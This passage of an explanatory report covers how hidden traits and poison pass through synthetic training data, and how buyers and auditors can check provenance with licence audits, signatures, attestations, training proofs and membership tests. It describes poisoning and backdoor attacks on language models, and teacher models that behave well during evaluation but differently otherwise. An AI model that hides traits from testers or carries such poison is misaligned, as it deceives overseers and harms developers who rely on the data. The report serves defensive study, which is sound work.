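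Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the transfer during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, they limited how far a student model could move along a direction associated with the trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent with little loss of accuracy on the main task. However, they had to know the trait to find the direction.

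Egan and colleagues tried to find a hidden trait without knowing what it was. Their method, STIFLE, uses several datasets on different tasks, all generated by the same teacher model. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. Learning to write code should change the weights differently from learning to summarise news, but a hidden trait should change them in much the same way each time.

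Suppose a trait contributes changes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 across three datasets, while a skill contributes 2, 6 and 10. The skill would dominate a simple average, at 6 against 1. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which gives about 150 for the trait and 0.6 for the skill, so the trait's small but steady change now outweighs the skill's. More exactly, the method estimates the trait's direction as S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how the changes vary across datasets.

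The test used nine tasks to estimate the direction and a tenth to check it. Removing the direction from the student's weights suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Greatly amplifying the direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a developer could discover the trait by reading those answers.

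STIFLE is the most promising detector so far, but Egan and colleagues tested it on only one model, with LoRA and animal preferences, and did not test backdoors. They also used the same prompt for every task to give the teacher its preference, which helps to make the trait consistent. STIFLE always returns some direction, which may represent an ordinary skill, so someone still has to interpret it.

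| Approach | Does the tester need to know the trait? | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or classifying the data (Cloud and colleagues) | No, but the search was unreliable | Only the data |
| Data attribution (Weckbecker and colleagues) | Yes | A model that has already acquired the trait |
| Divergence tokens | Not exactly, but it helps to choose the comparisons | Versions of the teacher with other preferences |
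| Limiting movement during training (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Control of the student's training |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | No | Several varied datasets from one teacher, and the base model |

### Visible poison often stays behind

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that models poisoned by ordinary attacks rarely pass the poison on through their synthetic data. They poisoned models, had them answer normal requests, and found the planted content in fewer than 0.1 per cent of the answers.

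Planted behaviour usually concerns one subject or needs a trigger. A model poisoned to praise a particular politician will do so when asked about him, but few people who generate training data ask about him. In the collections of requests that Liang and colleagues analysed, at most 0.24 per cent touched on the poisoned subjects. Adding more poison to the first model doesn't raise this share, because the attacker doesn't choose the requests.

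The low rate is reassuring for small datasets. But 0.1 per cent of a million records is 1,000, which can be enough to plant a behaviour. Liang and colleagues searched for visible planted content, so their result doesn't rule out a hidden signal in the other answers.

An attack designed to spread can pass on hidden behaviour more reliably. When Liang and colleagues modified the attack in this way, the student models showed the planted behaviour about as often as the poisoned models that had generated their training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, in which a planted preference passed between different model families and survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although audits of the finished model sometimes detected it.

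This weakens the reassuring finding that subliminal learning needs a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes transfer within one model as the most consistent case. Accidental transfer is probably a small risk for a developer who buys data from an honest vendor whose generator is unrelated to the developer's model. But a different base model is not adequate protection against a vendor, contractor or intruder who has prepared the data to carry a preference.

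The evidence that subliminal learning causes serious harm is weaker than the evidence that it occurs. Most studies use favourite animals because these are easy to measure, but a slight preference for one animal is harmless. The main exceptions are the experiments with misaligned teacher models. All the models tested were also much less capable than the leading models of October 2026, and nobody has reported finding subliminal learning in a commercial product.

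### Checking the teacher as well as the data

A buyer who inspects a delivered dataset can find wrong answers, personal details, repetitive text and open expressions of an unwanted view. Inspection catches ordinary contamination and much visible poison. It can't establish that the teacher had no unwanted trait, because a dataset can pass on such a trait even if every record is correct and harmless. In the owl experiment, the data contained only numbers, so reading it would not have revealed the teacher's trait.

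The teacher is often easier to test. The model that wrote the owl lists would have named owls if asked for its favourite animal, and the misaligned teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generating model directly. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and their training data as well as the models' behaviour.

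Knowing which model generated the data is useful because it shows whether the teacher and the planned student share a base model. This can easily happen by coincidence, if a vendor and its customer choose the same popular open model, or by design, if a developer trains each new version of its model on data from the previous one.

But the model's name doesn't fully identify the teacher. In the owl experiment, the teacher and the control had the same name and weights, and differed only in the system prompt. So the buyer also needs to know what prompts and fine-tuning the vendor used, and should test the generator as the vendor ran it. A vendor's instruction to write warmly about a client's products could influence a model trained on the generator's maths problems, even if the problems never mention those products.

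Tests of the teacher can easily miss a trait that nobody thought to ask about, or a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. Cloud and colleagues are especially concerned about models that behave well during evaluation but differently otherwise, since such a teacher could pass every test and still transmit its hidden behaviour.

The buyer can also test the student before and after fine-tuning, with the system prompt it will have in service and with others. Zhao and Zhong's results are a reason to test for related traits as well as the suspected one. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers even when the data carries no hidden behaviour, so a control student gives a fairer comparison if the vendor allows access to the generator. The buyer would have an unmodified copy of the generator answer the same requests, train a second student on those answers, and compare the two students.

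## What can records and signatures prove about a dataset?

A teacher model's system prompt and fine-tuning may leave no readable trace in the data it generates, so a buyer has to learn about them from records. But dataset records are often missing or wrong, even on something as basic as the licence.

### Labels that don't match

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, ran the best-known audit of dataset licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and Longpre and colleagues later published the audit in a journal. The team took 44 popular fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 datasets and gathered every licence reported for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and the research index Papers with Code, and in the original paper. An annotator then looked for a licence that the makers had attached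 to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code, and classified it by what it allowed. If a dataset had several such licences, the strictest counted. Volunteers also went through about 500 papers to find where the text had originally come from.

Between 69 and 72 per cent of the datasets had no stated licence on the three websites, and the audit cut this to about 30 per cent. Many of the existing labels were wrong. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the auditors agreed about only 176. They found no licence for 164 and restrictions to non-commercial or academic use on the other 122. Contributors had often wrongly assumed that the licence for a project's code also covered its data. Some of the disagreement comes from the auditors' rules. For example, they treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although those terms may not bind someone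 who never agreed to them. The Initiative has since extended its auditing to speech and video.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licences through 232,270 supply chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub that uses the model. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had one 88.8 per cent of the time. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled pictures, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one.

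Share-alike licences require anything derived from a work to carry the same terms, yet of the 15,678 chains that began with one, only 739 (4.7 per cent) still had one at the application. Among chains that began with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, 95.1 per cent still had one. The application's label is therefore poor evidence of the terms on the data. A lost label doesn't always mean that someone broke a licence, because it is often unclear whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it.

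The true situation may be better or worse, because the study could include only models whose makers declare their training datasets in Hugging Face's metadata, and just 7.1 per cent do. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a licensed model used an unlicensed dataset, so correcting the records of a few popular datasets would help a great deal.

Even an accurate licence label may not give users the rights it names. Permissive licences such as MIT require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 per cent of permissively labelled datasets lacked the full licence text and only 2.3 per cent had both the text and the notice. Among the applications on GitHub, whose developers have had decades to acquire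 the habit, 74.2 per cent had both.

Once the labels are right, programs can do much of the checking. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and reported that it could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. But such a program can't help with undisclosed data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of Hugging Face model downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Because these figures count downloads rather than models, a few very popular models could explain much of the fall.

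### Formats for the record

A standard format lets a program find the same information in every record and detect when it is missing. *PROV-DM*, a general scheme from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance in terms of things, activities and the people or organizations responsible. In the liming example, the forum post and the rewritten paragraph would be things, the rewriting would be an activity, and the company that ran the generator would be the responsible party.

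Nineteen members of the Data & Trust Alliance, among them Pfizer, Walmart and IBM, wrote a provenance format for data that passes between organisations. Version 1.0.0 was published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. OASIS, a standards organisation, took over the work in 2025. Its *Call for Participation* describes a plan to label individual tables and columns as well as whole databases, which would help when one column comes from a different supplier. The first draft of the new standard is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS asked for comments by 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

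Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, began as a way to help software find and load datasets. It describes the files, their formats and how the records are organised. In version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) added usage policies and provenance in a form programs can act on.

A bill of materials lists a dataset as one component of a larger system. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software, both now cover datasets. Someone who learns that a dataset is faulty can search the bills of materials for products that contain it.

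The C2PA standard covers content credentials, which are signed histories of individual media files that include a hash of the content. If a dataset maker shrinks a picture, the hash no longer matches unless the shrinking program adds its own signed statement. Many websites remove credentials when users upload pictures, so a missing credential is weak evidence of where a picture came from.

| Format | What it describes | Main contents | Version |
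|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance, now OASIS | A dataset passing between organisations | Issuer, origin, dates, method of collection, consent, licence, intended use | 1.0.0 (2024); OASIS draft (May 2026) |
| Croissant | A dataset that software will load | File locations and hashes, formats, fields, licence, provenance, usage policies | 1.1 (February 2026) |
| SPDX | A dataset within a software or AI system | Type, size, collection, preprocessing, known bias, personal information | Dataset section added in 3.0 (2024) |
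| CycloneDX | The same | Contents, sensitivity, owner and others responsible | Dataset entries added in 1.5 (2023) |
| C2PA | One media file | Signed history of creation and edits, source files, content hash | Several since 2021 |

Croissant has the clearest evidence of adoption. When version 1.0 came out, Google Research's *Croissant* announced support from Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, three large dataset collections. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommended the format for its datasets track in 2024, and the ODI, a British data institute, names Common Crawl among the adopters of version 1.1. But Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically. A program can list a dataset's columns and file sizes, but it can't determine whether a contractor wrote the answers or pasted them from a chatbot. The number of Croissant files is therefore much better evidence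 of how far the format has spread than of how many datasets have a useful record of their history.

### Hashes and signatures

These fields are unreliable if anyone can edit the record unnoticed. The usual protection starts with a hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number written as 64 characters. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a customer who has the correct hash can download the file from anywhere and check that it hasn't been changed.

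The customer still needs a safe way to get the hash. If it's on the same web page as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

A digital signature solves most of this problem. The supplier creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The supplier then uses software to calculate a signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. The customer calculates the hash of the file that arrived and checks the signature against it. If they match, the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

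The customer must separately establish who that holder is, for instance through a certificate from an organisation that has checked the supplier's identity. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign whatever they like, just as the attackers used genuine credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM.

### One file among a million

A supplier could sign a single hash of a whole dataset, but a customer who wanted to check one file would then have to download everything. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. With four files, the supplier calculates their hashes, *h*₁ to *h*₄, then joins them in pairs and hashes each pair:

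*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄).

Hashing *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄, the combined hashes of the first and second pairs of files, gives the root, H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄). The supplier signs only the root. To show that the third file belongs to the set, the supplier sends it with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The customer hashes the file to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the signed root, the file is in the set. To pass off a false file, someone would have to find false neighbouring hashes that still led to the same root, and nobody knows how to do that.

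The same method works for 1,048,576 files, which is 2²⁰. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so it takes 20 rounds to reach the root. The supplier can prove that any one file is in the dataset by providing 20 hashes, one for each round. At 32 bytes each, they come to 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the file hashes would take about 34 megabytes. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof.

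A vendor can use this to show an auditor one record without revealing the others. It leaks slightly, because one of the 20 hashes belongs to a neighbouring record. If that record is just "yes" or "no", the auditor can hash both words and see which one matches. The vendor can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

It is harder to prove that a file is not in the dataset. The supplier can sort the file hashes numerically and show the two adjacent hashes that the missing one would fall between, provided that someone has checked the order. Even then, the proof covers only an exact copy. A customer who asked whether a dataset contained the wrong liming advice could get a valid proof that it didn't, even if the dataset contained the same advice with one extra space.

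### A chain of attestations

Hashes and signatures can also record how someone made a dataset. An attestation is a signed statement that a named party performed a named step on data with a given hash. For the liming paragraph, the crawl's operator would sign a statement that it collected a file with hash A at a certain time. The corpus maker would state that it filtered file A with a particular program to produce file B. The company running the generator would state that it rewrote B into C with a particular model and prompt. The vendor would state that it selected records from C to make D, the finished set.

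A buyer checks the chain backwards. The delivered file should have hash D, and the vendor's statement should list C as the input. The generator company's statement should list C as its output and B as its input, and so on back to the crawl. If someone altered the filtered corpus on its way to the generator, its hash would no longer be B and the two statements would not match.

Software developers already use such chains. With a system called in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may sign for each. A program then compares the attestations with the plan and reports any missing step or unauthorised signer. SLSA sets levels of assurance for these records. The lowest only requires the producer to supply a record of how it made the software. At higher levels, the build service signs the record and protects it against forgery by users. Model-signing tools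 apply the last part of the process to AI by hashing every file in a model's folder and signing the list of hashes. A dataset's owner can do the same.

Matching hashes show that the corpus maker started from the file the crawl's operator had signed. They don't show that the maker's filter turned A into B. Rerunning the filter would settle that, but the model's rewriting is harder to repeat. For checking how a model was made, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest verifying the repeatable steps with ordinary hashes and relying on attestations only for the rest. The same division would suit synthetic data, since it leaves buyers with fewer steps to take on trust.

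An in-toto statement can list any number of input files, although Cesarano and Monperrus doubt that in-toto and SLSA can represent data with several sources. They are more convincing when they complain that records often omit decisions, such as the minimum score a candidate needed to enter the dataset. A vendor who lowers that minimum from 4 to 3 changes the finished dataset even if the sources, prompts and models stay the same.

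### Public logs

A dishonest vendor could sign two versions of a dataset, sending clean data to most customers and altered data to one. Every customer's signature check would succeed. This is much harder to hide with a public log, a list that anyone can read and that its operator can add to but not change. The vendor enters the root hash of each release, and customers reject any dataset whose hash isn't in the log. The altered version's hash would then have to appear in the log, where other customers could see it and ask why there were two versions.

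The log's operator might also cheat by deleting an entry. To make deletions detectable, the log is itself a hash tree, and its operator regularly signs and publishes the root. Anyone who kept an earlier root can use a small number of hashes to check that the current log still contains all the old entries in the same order.

A log can also reveal a stolen key, since the supplier may notice a release it didn't make. This protects customers only if someone spots the release before they install it. The first malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about three hours at most, so a supplier who checked the log once a day would probably have been too late.

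### Datasets made of links

An image dataset that contains only web addresses needs a hash for each picture, because someone who takes over an expired domain can replace the pictures without changing the hash of the list. The dataset's maker stores each picture's hash beside its address, and the customer's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match.

The check also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons. A website may compress its pictures to load faster, convert them to a new format or add a logo. The new versions look much the same to a person, but their hashes are completely different.

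Suppose a list has a million picture addresses, of which 850,000 still work. Websites have harmlessly altered 100,000 of those pictures, and an attacker has replaced 50. The check removes all 50, but it also discards the 100,000 harmless ones, nearly 12 per cent of the available pictures. That may still be worthwhile, because the 50 would be about 0.006 per cent of the downloaded pictures, and in Carlini and colleagues' experiment a far smaller share made a model mislabel its target most of the time. The losses also won't be random. If one large photo-sharing site converts all its pictures, the dataset loses everything from that site, and perhaps most of the dataset's holiday photographs.

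A perceptual hash, which stays similar when a picture is resized or compressed, would accept more pictures with harmless changes. But it is less secure, because an attacker can design a different picture to match. The maker could instead distribute the pictures themselves, which avoids the problem but brings back the copyright issues and storage costs that led to lists of links. And no stored hash can reveal that an attacker altered a picture before the maker compiled the list.

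### What a valid chain proves

A valid chain of signatures proves that the holders of particular keys signed the statements, and that neither the statements nor the data has changed since. It doesn't prove that the first signer told the truth or that the content is harmless. Everyone who handled the incorrect liming advice could sign truthful statements about handling it, and a false claim that agronomists wrote a dataset would pass down the chain unchanged.

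An attacker inside the process can also obtain valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an intruder who takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The cluster signs the model as usual, so the poisoned model has a valid attestation. In their view, systems such as in-toto and SLSA only move the trust from the file to whoever signs for it. A hijacked data-processing server would likewise give a poisoned dataset a valid signature.

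Defenders of attestations can reply that knowing whom you are trusting is useful in itself. A supplier who has signed a false statement can't later deny making it or quietly replace it, so a customer has evidence for a complaint. Someone who finds a fault can also trace where the data went.

LAION-5B is a list of about five billion captioned pictures used to train several well-known image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody could list all of those models because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no software connected the dataset with the models derived from it. A chain of attestations could have given the investigators much of that list, though it wouldn't have kept the images out of the dataset.

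Records can also limit how much a supplier has to recall. Suppose a vendor learns that one contractor pasted chatbot answers into 3,000 of the 400,000 examples it has sold. If each batch has an attestation naming its contractor, the vendor can tell customers which 3,000 to remove. Otherwise it has to withdraw everything or ask customers to accept not knowing which examples are affected. Removing examples from a dataset doesn't remove their effects from a model already trained on them, but the developer at least knows to test for those effects.

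The case for recall is stronger than the case for deterrence. Signatures may deter a large vendor with a contract and a reputation to lose, but someone who uploads a poisoned dataset from a new account can discard the key and open another account. Recall fails wherever the chain of records has a gap, and companies have reasons to leave gaps. Cesarano and Monperrus note that training methods may be trade secrets and that disclosure can increase a company's legal liability. They propose that companies attest to one property of the data without revealing the rest, but there is no agreement yet on what each company should attest or who may see it. Proving that a developer trained on a dataset requires a different kind of proof, even when the dataset's chain of records is complete.

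### What a record of synthetic data should add

For synthetic data, the record has to describe the generator as well as the data, and in more detail than the model's name.

| What to record | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| The teacher's exact version, its base model and any fine-tuning | To test the right model, and to see whether it shares a base model with the student |
| The system prompt and the prompt for each record | To find instructions that don't show in the output |
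| The seed data, with its own provenance | To trace inherited errors, private details and licence terms |
| The temperature, other settings and version of the generating program | To explain why the output is narrow or why two batches differ |
| The filters, the judge models with their prompts, the pass marks and the rejected records | To see how selection changed the data |
| A hash of each record and of the finished set | To establish which version the developer used |

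Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, propose a similar minimum and add that a record must specify how its parts are related. A vendor might generate a paragraph from one document and later file it beside another on the same subject. If the record only lists a document next to each paragraph, no later analysis of the stored record can determine whether the paragraph was generated from the second document or only filed with it. The entry should therefore use "generated from" for the source document and separate terms, such as "selected into" or "reviewed as", for other relationships.

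They tested their approach on their own company's data, synthetic Japanese speech that imitates care workers handing over to colleagues. Each of the 113 clips they examined was correctly linked to a recording, a transcript, a written note and a checklist of facts. Two releases of the dataset had fixed versions, and no scenario appeared in both the training and test portions of either. This record-keeping is careful by the standards of most public datasets.

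The record was still not enough to trace the clips to their exact origins. It listed the generating models by general name, without their exact versions. It also left out which speech software and which version of the company's code had produced each clip, and one of the prompts used for checking had no version number. These details are easy to save when a program creates the record, but may be impossible to recover later.

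The study covers only an hour and a half of speech, and the company has an interest in showing that buyers should value good records, because it may charge for access to the data. But the study's most useful finding is a list of faults in the company's own records. Reviewers changed eight of the 12 notes they were asked to correct, but Chang and Zhu are careful not to treat this as an error rate, because the 12 were not a representative sample. A buyer who saw only a field marked "human-reviewed" would not have known how few notes the reviewers had corrected or how the company had chosen those notes.

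## Can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

A finished model doesn't show whether its developer used a particular dataset, even a well-documented one. This is because, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, the model's weights contain no links back to the training data. If the developer cooperates, an outsider can check its declaration of what data it used. Otherwise, the outsider has to look for traces of particular data in the model's behaviour.

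### Retracing the training

A developer could train a model on one dataset and hand over another. Repeating the training run might expose a large lie, but it would take as much compute as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a check that takes less compute, which they call proof of training data.

Before training, the developer hashes every item of data, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result. A public program uses this last hash as the seed to generate the model's random starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data. Changing one character of one item would change the seed and therefore the whole order. The developer then trains as usual, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

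The auditor first recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the training data match it. Without this step, a dishonest developer could fake its model's training history, for instance by choosing "random" starting weights that were already close to the finished ones.

The next test relies on temporary memorisation. A model predicts a text better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The usual measure is loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Low loss means that the model found the text unsurprising. For an item *d* and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

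M(*d*, W) = (average loss on text kept out of training) − (loss on *d*).

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If M doesn't jump for many items from one stretch of training, the developer may have skipped them or made up the checkpoint. Running this test on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training.

Last, the auditor reruns a few stretches of training. It starts from one saved checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint. Hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the auditor allows a small gap.

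Choi and colleagues tried this on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 stretches. The tests detected a history that joined two separate training runs, another with invented checkpoints in between, and stretches in which the developer had skipped data. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because an auditor can't test whether the model has memorised unknown items. But when the team added 5 per cent program code to one stretch, the weights moved suspiciously far, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy.

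An auditor can miss small additions to the training data. If a developer hides extra data in nine of the 18 stretches and the auditor reruns three at random, the auditor has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the nine. If the extra data is in a single stretch, the chance falls to one in six, unless the addition is detectable from the weights. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up less than 0.1 per cent of one stretch, far below the smallest addition tested here. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations on this scale. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, and it requires the developer to show its data and weights to the auditor.

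### Proofs that hide the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer first commits to its data and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them. It then expresses the training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The checker uses random challenges instead of going through every equation. These reduce a claim about a sum of a million terms to about 20 short rounds, and a false claim would almost certainly fail one of them.

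Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers each step of LoRA fine-tuning, including the update to the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list its proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the upper figure, a job of 1,000 steps would take about four minutes to run and nearly three days to prove. Memory is also a limit. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements, one 13-billion-parameter configuration didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte processor but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

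Proofs of full training have handled only much smaller models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a modest image-recognition network. In their own method, the developer instead commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. The proof can stop a developer from lying about its model's loss on a disputed article, but it doesn't show that the model trained on the article.

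Even a proof of every training step shows only that the developer trained the model on the committed data. If the developer describes that data as licensed news, somebody still has to match the commitment to a dataset whose contents are known. A proof of fine-tuning also does not show how someone else trained the base model.

Secure hardware is faster, but outsiders have to trust the chip's maker. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can sign an attestation that gives the hash of the program running inside. If that program hashes its training data as it reads it, the attestation can cover the data too. Most of the available environments are on general-purpose processors, and training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). NVIDIA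 has extended the protection to graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training. Its system encrypts the links between processors and attests to both kinds of chip, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

A compromise is to train on ordinary hardware and do only the checking on secure hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company records commitments while fine-tuning a model at full speed. A customer can later pick blocks of the calculation for the secure hardware to repeat. The overhead stays low because most blocks go unchecked, so a developer who cheated in only a few of them would probably go undetected, as with Choi and colleagues' reruns.

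### Testing for one document

Without the developer's help, an outsider can try membership inference, the kind of test that can reveal a patient behind an artificial hospital table. The simplest version asks whether the model's loss on a document is unusually low. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so better versions compare the suspect model with a reference model that didn't train on the document:

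score = (reference model's loss) − (suspect model's loss).

A dull press release with a loss of 2.1 in both the reference model and the suspect model scores zero. An odd poem with a loss of 3.9 in the reference model and 3.4 in the suspect model scores 0.5, which suggests that the suspect model trained on it. The test needs the probability the model gives to each token, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that this requirement prevents many such tests from running on closed commercial models.

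Several early studies reported good results on language models, but they had often measured other differences between the texts a model had trained on (members) and those it had not (non-members). A popular benchmark took its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after 2023, so a test could score well by detecting mentions of recent events. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that tests did much better with such a gap in dates than without one, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that tests could tell the two groups apart without using the model.

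In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of texts that were and weren't in a model's training data, matching the two groups in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. To check the match, they had a program guess which group each text belonged to from its words alone, and it did no better than chance. The best of the 18 membership tests they evaluated reached an average AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, some tests' AUC changed by as much as 0.42, more than the best test's 0.18 advantage over chance.

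An outsider who accuses a developer needs a test with a low false-positive rate, the share of unused documents that the test wrongly flags. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this rate under conditions better than any outsider will have. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, substituting the chosen documents for some of the original data. The original model had seen the same data in the same order apart from these substitutions, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

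The test had an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had seen once. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, it caught 3.8 per cent of the used ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8 per cent, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it further, to 31.4 per cent.

Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data. If the test catches 3.8 per cent of those 1,000, it correctly flags 38 documents. It also wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so most of the flagged documents were not in the training data. If it catches 31.4 per cent, it correctly flags 314 and still wrongly flags 90. Detection is much easier when the model has seen a document repeatedly. The test caught most scientific papers once the model had seen each one between four and eight times.

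The experiment also shows that a paper's topic can mislead an outsider. Training once on a paper from the arXiv repository lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 0.023 per token more than on its unused partner. But loss also fell by 0.042 per token on arXiv papers left out of training, apparently because the model had trained on similar ones. Someone who saw only the drop in loss could have mistaken an unused paper for a used one.

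Other strong tests give similar results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used 128 reference models for each test, on models of up to a billion parameters. With ordinary training, the AUC stayed below 0.7. In one case, half of all the candidates were in the training data, compared with 713 of the 1,000 that the test rated most likely to be. Training data is easier to detect in fine-tuned models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 19.8 per cent of members on one dataset, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

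### Who sets the false-positive rate?

These researchers all knew what their models had trained on, so they could count how often a test wrongly identified a document as training data. An outsider testing a commercial model can't do this, and in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests are therefore unfit as proof. Measuring the error rate would require training the same model without the disputed document, which nobody outside the company has the means to do. Testing the model on newer articles instead doesn't solve the problem, because they differ from the disputed document in date and subject.

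A positive score may also mean that the model saw a near-copy of a document, or a quotation from it, rather than the document itself. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that near-copies invalidate any claim about one exact record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined an auditor presenting such a test to a jury. The accused company could discredit the auditor by running the test on similar items it had never trained on, since many of those would also come out positive.

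### Pooling many documents

A publisher may care more about whether a developer trained on its archive than about any one article. Dataset inference tests this by combining weak evidence from many items. If training lowers the loss on each article by only a tenth of the usual variation between articles, the loss on one article is almost no evidence. Averaging over 900 articles reduces that variation 30-fold, making the effect three times as large as the remaining noise.

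Banaei and colleagues found that far fewer items can be enough. With their nearly perfect reference model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Reaching the same rates took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in another order, which is more realistic for someone who has an open training recipe, and 87 pairs with the public checkpoint from before mid-training.

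These figures depend on having unused documents that closely resemble the used ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) suggests that a trusted arbiter run the comparison for an author who believes a developer used their books. The author might offer unpublished drafts for comparison, but Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft. Publication also leads other people to write about a book online, so a model that never saw the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a name their author had considered and dropped.

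### Random canaries

Someone who plans ahead can avoid these problems. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 reference codes at random, adds it to an article, and keeps the other 999 private. Later it measures the suspect model's loss on the article with each code. If the published version has the lowest loss, that is strong evidence that the model trained on it. Some codes may be easier to predict than others, but because the newspaper picked at random, a model that didn't train on the article has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its lowest loss on the published version.

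More generally, if there are N equally likely versions and the published one ranks among the best *k*, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/N. The test doesn't require training another model or knowing anything else about the training data. The probability that two independent canaries would both rank in the top ten of 1,000 by chance is 1 in 10,000.

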